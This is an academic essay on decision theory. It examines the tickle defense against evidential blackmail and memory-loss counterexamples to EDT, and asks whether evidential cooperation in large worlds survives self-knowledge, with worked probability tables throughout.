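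Demski also tried to apply the tickle defense. If the argument for paying is sound, the agent can recognize this and work out that the researcher expected it to pay. That knowledge screens off its act from the prediction. When the agent supposes it refuses, it still believes the researcher expected payment, so it considers a scandal no more likely than if it pays. It therefore refuses, which contradicts the assumption that the argument for paying was sound.

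Demski found this implausible, because an agent that supposes it refuses may well conclude that the argument for paying fails and that the researcher foresaw this. Which supposition is right depends on how the agent imagines doing something it doesn't expect to do. We can make the question precise by adding accidents to the termite case. Suppose the predictor always foresees what the woman will conclude, but she has a 1% chance of accidentally doing the opposite, and the predictor can't foresee these accidents.

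| Her credence, before the letter, that she would conclude in favor of paying | P(termites) if she pays | P(termites) if she refuses | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | About 0 | 0.0001 | Refusing |
| 99% | About 0 | 0.01 | Paying |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 0.50 | Paying |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | Paying |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Refusing |

Demski's argument works in the top row. The woman is so sure she will conclude in favor of paying that if she refused, it would almost certainly be by accident and in a house without termites. But if this argument leads her to refuse, she can't stay so sure of that conclusion. Once her doubt exceeds about one in a thousand, EDT recommends paying again. She can consistently be certain that she will refuse, as in the last row, but a doubt of only one in ten million is enough to make EDT recommend paying. If the predictor can foresee accidents too, her credence that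 she will pay has to be exactly zero for EDT not to recommend paying. Yudkowsky and Soares object that EDT then gets the right answer only if someone else has worked it out and convinced her that she will follow it.

Demski's second objection to his own argument was that an agent may be unable to predict its act. Some theoretical designs for AI agents include a "chicken rule": if the agent can prove that it will do something, it does something else. This prevents it from proving what it will do, so it never has to evaluate an act that it has already ruled out. An agent like this can't work out that it will pay, but it knows that the researcher predicted correctly. Refusing would therefore mean a scandal, so it pays.

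### A case without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a counterexample that didn't depend on a remarkable predictor. A gang abducts John and tosses a fair coin where he can't see it. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before then, he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, and 90% of the time its color matches the coin (green for heads, red for tails). Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it is sure to flash red in any later round. The gang then erases his memory of the round. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

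If he is someone who doesn't pay, the light is a normal signal, and the probability of tails is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the device in the first. Given tails, a payer sees red with probability 0.9 in the first round and 0.99 in the second. Given heads, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.19. If the two rounds count equally:

P(tails | red, pays) = (0.9 + 0.99) / (0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.867

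P(tails | red, doesn't pay) = (0.9 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9

John considers torture 3.3 percentage points less likely if he pays, so EDT recommends paying. But the gang tortures half of the people who pay and half of the people who don't. Payers see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends them false warnings. Customers who pay the fee have as many migraines as before. EDT would not recommend paying for future false warnings, but under EDT it would be good news to learn that one had paid for them in the past, and John's payment is news of that kind.

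Evidentialists often defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. Here that test favors the people who don't pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein think the tickle defense obviously can't help John, because what matters is his choice and not any belief or desire that precedes it. A defender could reply that John's choice tells him nothing about the other round. If he knows himself well enough to know what he does when he sees red, choosing now gives him no further evidence. His choice is evidence about the other round only if he is confident that his choices match but doesn't know what they are.

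Alice has the same relation to a twin who reasons as she does. Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a version with twins instead of memory loss, for readers who think that forgetting is itself irrational. It would be hard for an evidentialist who cooperates with her twin to deny the premise consistently, but Eells could, because he wanted self-knowledge to remove such correlations everywhere.

John's reasoning also depends on what he should learn from seeing red *now*. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, his only evidence about the coin is that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein concede this, but say that most philosophers reject the thesis. They also avoid the problem by adding a second coin, which decides which light is bright and which is dim. John then never has the same experience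 twice, so the thesis no longer affects the calculation, and the probabilities are again 0.867 and 0.9.

Requiring John's choice to be ratifiable would plausibly also stop him from paying. Isaacs and Levinstein distrust this requirement because it sometimes rules out every act, as in Death in Damascus. In any case, they are arguing against EDT in its original form.

### Choosing before the letter comes

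An updateless agent would not pay in any of these cases. Before the letter comes, the woman can compare a policy of paying, which loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars on average, with a policy of refusing, which loses 10,000. John can see before the first flash that he faces a 50% chance of torture under either policy and that paying costs money.

This approach also distinguishes two kinds of letter that EDT treats alike. Suppose the predictor wrote to everyone and put termites in the houses of people she predicted would refuse to pay. A policy of paying would then cost each person 1,000 dollars, and a policy of refusing would cost 1,000,000. An updateless agent would pay this predictor, but not the original one, because here a policy of paying does make termites less likely. An EDT agent who has received a letter pays both.

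Some evidentialists don't want this help. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers bets in which an agent is unsure where or when she is. It argues that she should bind herself in advance if she can, but that otherwise she has no reason to decide as if she lacked her present evidence, because the alternatives she once considered possible don't exist. In the letter case, this means that the woman should block the predictor's mail if someone warns her and pay if nobody does. The position is consistent, but it accepts the advice that critics of EDT consider absurd.

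### Whether the reader might be in a simulation

The woman could perhaps regain some of her earlier ignorance without setting any evidence aside. In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) agrees with Neal that people can't tell whether they are the predictor's simulation, since a simulation that could tell would be useless for predicting them. He adds that this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless".

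Suppose the predictor always simulates the woman reading the letter, whether or not the real house has termites. Suppose also that the simulated woman is conscious, cares about the real woman's money and chooses as she does. Then someone reads the letter in every case, so the woman can't treat its arrival as she did before. What she should conclude depends on how people should learn from facts about their own position.

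| What she learns from finding herself with the letter | P(termites) if she pays | P(termites) if she refuses | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that somebody reads it | 0.01 | 0.01 | Refusing |
| Also that worlds with more readers of it are more likely | 0.005 | 0.020 | Paying |

The two probabilities in the second row differ because the number of readers depends on her choice. If she pays, a world without termites has two readers, one simulated and one real, and a world with termites has only the simulated one. If she refuses, the counts are reversed.

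So the reply works in the first row and fails in the second. The rule in the first row amounts to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which would also have stopped John from paying in the original version of his case. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the rule in the second row, among others. The essay also notes that the first rule is sure to match the best advance policy only under strong conditions, such as the agent caring about the payoffs of everyone in her situation as much as her own.

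Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) develop the simulation idea further for CDT in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They prove that in a wide class of problems, CDT combined with a generalized version of the second rule permits the policy that the agent would have chosen in advance. For predictors who don't run simulations, they suggest that an agent should perhaps still think that she might *be* the prediction, if identifying with something requires only that it behaves as she does. Someone who doubts that a prediction can have a point of view won't accept this.

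Their method also requires the behavior of predictors and twins to vary continuously with the agent's policy. For some problems where this behavior changes abruptly, Cooper and colleagues find that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs will always make CDT agree with the policy that would be best to choose in advance. These results do little to help an evidentialist who has received a letter, because CDT already recommends refusing to pay, and the rule for self-locating beliefs that suits CDT makes EDT recommend paying.

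### A correlation that runs through the choice

The lesion affects choice through a desire, but the letter's author responds to what the woman will choose, and the rigged device responds to what John chooses. The woman and John lack only the result of their own deliberation, so even complete knowledge of their desires would give them no information about termites or the coin.

This is awkward for the principle of treating only the output of one's decision procedure as open, which allowed an evidentialist to smoke and also cooperate with a twin. If R describes the woman's procedure and the predictor is always right about her conclusion, then:

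P(termites | R, letter, she concludes in favor of paying) = 0

P(termites | R, letter, she concludes in favor of refusing) = 1

The principle therefore recommends paying. Her certainty about her conclusion doesn't change this, because the principle evaluates conclusions and so ignores the accidents that helped Demski's argument.

An evidentialist could try to cooperate with her twin and still refuse to pay by counting only the correlations that existed before she received any evidence. Alice's conclusion is correlated with her twin's before either of them receives any evidence, whereas the woman's conclusion is correlated with termites only after the letter comes, and John's with the coin only after he sees red. But counting only the earlier correlations means evaluating her choice without taking the letter into account, as an updateless agent does, and knowing her own desires would not give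 her a reason to do that.

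## How much correlation remains with distant agents who have other values

An evidentialist's reason to cooperate with a twin applies at any distance, because her choice is evidence about what anyone who reasons as she does will choose. A large enough universe may contain a great many such reasoners whom she can never meet or affect. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that she should promote these agents' values, because her doing so is evidence that they promote hers.

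### The argument for cooperating at a distance

Oesterheld set out the proposal in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". His argument has five steps:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains many other civilizations, most of them too far away for any influence to pass between them and us.
2. Some of their members think about decisions like this one much as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
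3. Many of these agents want different things from us, but they and we all care about what happens in places we can't reach.
4. Each of us sometimes has the chance to do a lot for other agents' values at little cost to our own.
5. If we take such chances, that is evidence that similar agents take theirs, and some of them will be helping our values. We can expect to gain more than we give up.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with very little of it left. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Another agent, who cares mostly about art, lives in a world that has plenty of art but also wars and lonely people. She could relieve some of this suffering with little loss of art. If the two agents reason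 alike, the first agent's creating the happy society is evidence that the art lover relieves suffering in her own world.

This works only because the two have different values. If everyone who reasoned like the suffering reducer also cared only about suffering, they would already be doing what she wants. Her creating the happy society would then be evidence that they were neglecting suffering too. ECL therefore needs agents who make decisions in similar ways but have different values.

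Oesterheld thinks that treating one's own choice as evidence about other people's choices seldom matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other. This reasoning is more relevant to distant agents, because nobody has observed them and can report what they chose.

### Why self-knowledge can reverse the advice

Suppose there are 10,000 distant agents with other values. Each one that cooperates gives Alice a benefit of 0.01, and cooperating costs her 1. Let d be the amount by which her cooperating, instead of refusing, raises her credence that any given one of them cooperates. Under EDT, cooperating is better than refusing by

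10,000 × 0.01 × d − 1 = 100d − 1

so she should cooperate only if d is greater than 0.01.

If Alice knows little about herself, d could easily be that large. She might think that evolution either tends to make intelligent creatures kind or doesn't, just as the children's home was either generous or harsh. Her own cooperation would then be evidence that creatures everywhere are kind, and d might be 0.2. Once she knows that she is kind, this part of the correlation disappears. The only remaining source is the chance that a distant agent's reasoning must reach the same conclusion as hers. She put this chance at 0.3 for Bob, but it might be 0.005 for a creature that evolved on another planet.

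| What Alice knows about herself | d | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0.2 | 20 | 19 |
| Her values and how she decides | 0.005 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

These values of d are only illustrations. Nobody has a good way to measure the real values, and the advice depends on whether they are above or below 0.01.

Proponents of ECL reply that the number of agents is probably enormous. Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Likewise, with a million distant agents instead of 10,000, Alice should cooperate whenever d is above 0.0001.

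That assumes that each of the million still gives her 0.01. Oesterheld's own example calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that n agents all choose alike, and that each can either produce an amount u for its own values or an amount b for each of k other agents picked at random. If they all help others, any one of them has a k/n chance of helping Alice, so she expects

n × (k/n) × b = kb

and should cooperate if kb is greater than u. The size of the population has dropped out, because more helpers also means more agents to help. If her choice only shifts each agent's probability by d, she expects to gain dkb, and a larger population still doesn't make up for a small d. Large numbers are useful only when a single act benefits everyone who holds some value, as creating the happy society does.

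A small d can also describe two different situations. Each of the 10,000 agents might independently have a 1 in 200 chance of reasoning as Alice does, in which case about 50 of them almost certainly do. Or there might be a 1 in 200 chance that they all do, and otherwise none does. EDT assigns both situations the same value, but in the second Alice will almost certainly give something up and gain nothing. The question-and-answer collection *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes the second situation as unlikely unless one is very confident in CDT. But doubt about whether such different minds can share any reasoning would also create it, since that doubt would apply to all the agents at once.

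### Distant agents who share one's values

The calculation leaves out agents who share Alice's values. A universe large enough for ECL presumably contains some of them, and they are the most likely to reason as she does. When they cooperate, each gives up 1 unit of something she wants. If her cooperation makes each of them 95 percentage points more likely to cooperate, twenty such agents add an expected loss of 19 to her own loss of 1, which cancels the gain of 20 she expected when d was 0.2.

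Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, builds this into a general model. Players belong to types with different values and circumstances, and each player has credences about how common the types are. When the population is large, what a player gives up in her own part of the universe hardly matters. She benefits from a compromise if she expects to gain more from other types cooperating than she loses from her own type cooperating.

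One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma with two equally common types. A player who cooperates produces 2 units for every player, whatever their type. A player who defects produces 3 for players of his own type and nothing for the others. Treutlein assumes that players of the same type always choose alike. If d is the shift in the probability that the *other* type cooperates, and there are n other players, cooperating is better when

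d > 0.5 + 1/n

| Other players | d must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (impossible) |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500001 |

The threshold never falls below one half, however many players there are. Each cooperator of Alice's own type reduces her payoff by 1 unit and each cooperator of the other type increases it by 2, so her choice must be at least half as informative about the other type as about her own. The threshold is lower for acts that help others a great deal with little sacrifice. The suffering reducer gives up 1 to provide 100, so if the two types are equally common, her correlation with the other type needs to be only a hundredth as strong as her correlation with her own.

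Treutlein separately considers doubts about whether other players decide as Alice does. He divides each type into players who do and players whose choices are independent of hers. In a large population, a doubt that applies equally to every type makes no difference, because it reduces her gains and losses in the same proportion. A doubt that applies mainly to players with other values reduces the weight she should give them.

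The gains from trade can fall faster than this weight. Suppose there are two types, each player has one unit of resources, and investing x in a value produces √x. If each type gives the other half of the total weight, the best symmetric trade makes both 41% better off than if everyone acted for their own values. If each gives the other a quarter of the total, the gain is about 5%, and at a tenth it is 0.6%. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

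Treutlein uses a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, the *dependency equilibrium*, which is a set of credences about everyone's acts, shared by all the players, under which nobody performs an act with a lower EDT value than some alternative. He proves that any definite plan that leaves every type at least as well off as acting selfishly is an equilibrium of this kind. He proves this by constructing credences on which, if one player abandons the plan, all the others act selfishly too. The theorem shows that EDT permits cooperation given suitable credences, but it gives no reason to have them. Treutlein doesn't try to explain where correlations come from or how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other, and he acknowledges that it is too restrictive to assume that all the players share the same credences.

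He also proves that if the players' choices are independent, the only equilibria are the ordinary ones. When values add up across places, this means each player acts for its own values in its own part of the universe. So if self-knowledge removed all the correlation, as Eells wanted, there would be no case for ECL.

### Whether agents who reason alike want the same things

Some skeptics accept ECL in theory but deny that it should change what any human does. They argue that two agents who share EDT won't necessarily decide alike, and that human reasoning is so erratic that a person's conclusion may depend on her mood or on who presented the argument. Suppose that Alice, after lunch, plays a prisoner's dilemma against both her pre-lunch self and a randomly chosen follower of ECL from a distant planet. Her choice is surely better evidence of what her earlier self chose than of what the distant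 agent chose.

The skeptics draw an analogy to biology. Two animals that look and behave almost exactly alike usually inherited the likeness from a recent common ancestor, and only rarely evolved it separately. Agents who reason alike probably have a common origin too, such as the same genes or experiences, which also shapes their values. Most of the agents whose choices correlate with Alice's would then want roughly what she wants. She couldn't predict the values of the rest, so she could easily help the wrong ones.

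If this is right, the tickle defense weakens the case for ECL in two ways. Alice's knowledge that she is kind removes the correlation that comes from evolution, which connects her with creatures that have all sorts of values. The correlation that comes from shared reasoning remains, but it mostly connects her with agents who already share her values. Self-knowledge therefore reduces her correlation with the agents she could trade with, but not with those whose cooperation is a loss to her.

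*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) also offers a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably also advanced superintelligences. Suppose, for example, that Alice's choice raises the probability of the same choice by 0.9 for agents with her values and by 0.005 for equally many agents with other values. For a cooperative act to be worthwhile, it would have to benefit the others' values more than 180 times as much as it harmed hers.

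Oesterheld doubts that we correlate only with close copies of ourselves. He points out that an agent who uses EDT can have any values and can assign conditional probabilities in many different ways. This answers anyone who thinks EDT ties people to particular values, but it doesn't show that sharing EDT is enough to produce a correlation.

The lunch example has weaknesses too. It compares two individuals, but ECL also depends on how many agents of each kind there are. It makes correlation seem all or nothing, though a difference of one percentage point could be enough for some trades. And if Alice's mood can break her correlation with her pre-lunch self, it can also break her correlation with her near-copies, so she would lose less by cooperating. The skeptics need a claim about ratios, that similar values make similar reasoning much more likely. The biological comparison gives that claim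 some support but doesn't provide an estimate of the ratio.

### Committing to help before knowing how

A related objection is that distant agents face such different options that no act of theirs corresponds to Alice's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that they can all take the same step at a more abstract level. Any of them could commit to benefiting, from then on, the combined values of the agents with whom it cooperates in this way. The reply rests on three claims:

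- This commitment is a natural idea that many different agents would think of.
- Agents are able to make it.
- They are all in reasonably similar situations when they consider it.

If so, it doesn't matter that one agent will later make decisions about art and another about wild animals. Their values would matter less too, since the question of whether to join looks much the same to an agent who wants less suffering as to one who wants more art. This is the most direct answer to the claim that correlation depends on values.

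A commenter found the idea of committing to help other agents plausible enough to count in favor of ECL, but was unconvinced. Intending to help other agents doesn't ensure that one's future self will. If the commenter later gets the chance to do something excellent for other agents' values but poor for his own, his decision then will be evidence about agents in roughly his particular situation. He will also know whether his earlier commitment is really what moves him. If it isn't, the tickle defense applies, and his act is no evidence about which agents made the commitment. Cruder ways to bind his future self, such as spending time among people with other values to absorb some of them, are hard to reverse and make his situation less like anyone else's.

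The objection applies most strongly to humans, who can't reliably bind themselves. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would avoid it, but Finnveden shows that such an agent has to be correlated with others when it makes the change. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a game in which a player can pay 1 dollar to send the other 10. One possible successor never pays, and the other pays if its own choice is good enough evidence about its opponent's. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose the cooperative successor, and that her choice of successor is no evidence about his. The cooperative successor would pay, because it would expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 dollars. But Alice chooses the one that never pays, because she believes that paying would gain her nothing. Making ECL's abstract commitment is worthwhile for her only if it is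 evidence that agents with other values make it too.

### Credences that no observation corrects

Two evidentialists who agree about everything else could still disagree about d, with one putting it at 0.02 and the other at 0.005. With 10,000 distant agents, one would cooperate and the other would not, and it is hard to say what could show that either is wrong.

A smoker who wonders whether her craving screens off smoking from the lesion can check data on whether people with the craving smoke at the same rate with and without the lesion. Alice has no such data about d. Even with Bob, she could never observe what he would have done if she had chosen differently, and she can't observe what distant agents do at all.

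More data alone would not solve this problem. If Alice's reasoning ends in cooperation, supposing that it ends in refusal is like supposing that the second digit of π is 9. There seems to be no fact about whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if that digit were 9. People who are uncertain about mathematics still have opinions about such suppositions, based on rules of thumb that have worked well on questions with answers. But those answers test the rules only indirectly, so two reasoners could become equally good at predicting mathematical facts and still disagree about what would follow from false mathematical claims.

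Such a disagreement could make Alice and Bob keep missing chances to cooperate, and talking might not resolve it. Alice could promise to cooperate if Bob says "coconut", but this would reassure him only if his own rules of thumb already connect his saying it with her cooperating. Occasionally trying an act at random would produce some evidence, but it could also disrupt cooperation that was working.

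There are grounds for mild optimism. A reasoner doesn't know in advance which of her suppositions will turn out true, so she has to apply the same rules of thumb to all of them, and bad rules will sometimes fail. Some rules, such as those that lead her to conclude that a near-copy will do as she does, are so successful that any capable reasoner would probably share them. If a small set of such rules is enough to predict reasoning as complex as the agents' own, the agents will agree about every correlation that matters. One proponent of the problem estimates only a 20% chance that it would prevent superintelligent AI systems from coordinating, assuming that coordination is their sole aim and there are no other obstacles. However, as agents become more complex, the number of possible suppositions grows much faster than the number of observations.

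For people, the best available method may be to trust the rules of thumb with the best record on other questions. This is reasonable, but nobody has a record of predicting distant minds. Treutlein adds that Alice can't settle her credences about the other agents before she chooses. They are trying to work out what her choice indicates while she does the same with theirs, so how she intends to respond to them may affect what she should expect of them.

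### What evidence is worth paying for

If Alice doesn't know how strong the correlation is, she might try to find out. Finnveden showed that when Alice and Bob are in the same position, both should pay a small fee to learn whether cooperating is worthwhile. His results for less symmetrical cases are more surprising.

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, with a difference in probability of 0.5 each time. There is no correlation in the other direction, which could happen if each of them already had good evidence about what one of the others would do. Alice should send money to Carol, because that is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice. Sending it to Bob would only be evidence that Bob will send money to Carol. In general, each of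 them should send money to the person whose choice is evidence about their own.

Now suppose each difference of 0.5 reflects a 50% chance of a perfect connection and a 50% chance of none, independently for the three pairs. Alice can pay 10 cents to find out whether one pair of her choice is connected.

| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol regardless | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
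| Send it only if her choice is connected with Bob's | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol's choice is connected with hers | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

The policy in the middle row does badly because Bob is likely to follow the corresponding policy and send Alice money only if his choice is connected with Carol's, which is no use to Alice. Under the policy in the last row, Bob sends her money whenever her choice is connected with his, and those are the only cases in which she could influence him. Finnveden finds it "quite wild" that Alice should investigate who might influence her instead of whom she might influence.

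For ECL, this means that Alice should look for distant agents who would see their own choices as evidence about hers. This may rule out some of the most powerful agents. As *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out, a superintelligence that already knew everything about us would see our choices as settled, so it would have nothing left to influence.

An agent who can't bind her later self has less reason to investigate. She should gather only evidence that bears on both her present correlations and her later self's. Otherwise, either her later self will have no reason to act on the evidence, or she has no reason now to want her later self to act on it.

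Some of the evidence Alice would need is also unusual. She might be unsure whether a distant agent reasons like her, which is an ordinary empirical question, although one she can't investigate. Or she might know how both of them reason and still be unsure what credences to have about their choices. Finnveden allows that she could pay to learn what she would conclude on reflection, but warns that standard probability theory doesn't handle this sort of uncertainty well. The lack of anything to check her conclusion against also matters most for this second kind of uncertainty.

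His results don't extend to evidence about oneself, which can predictably weaken the correlation. When Alice knew little about herself, d was 0.2 and she wanted to cooperate. Suppose she thought herself equally likely to cooperate or refuse. If she cooperated without examining her motives, she would give up 1 unit but could expect 10 more from the distant agents than if she examined them and refused. EDT would therefore have her give up up to 9 more units to avoid the self-knowledge that the tickle defense relies on.
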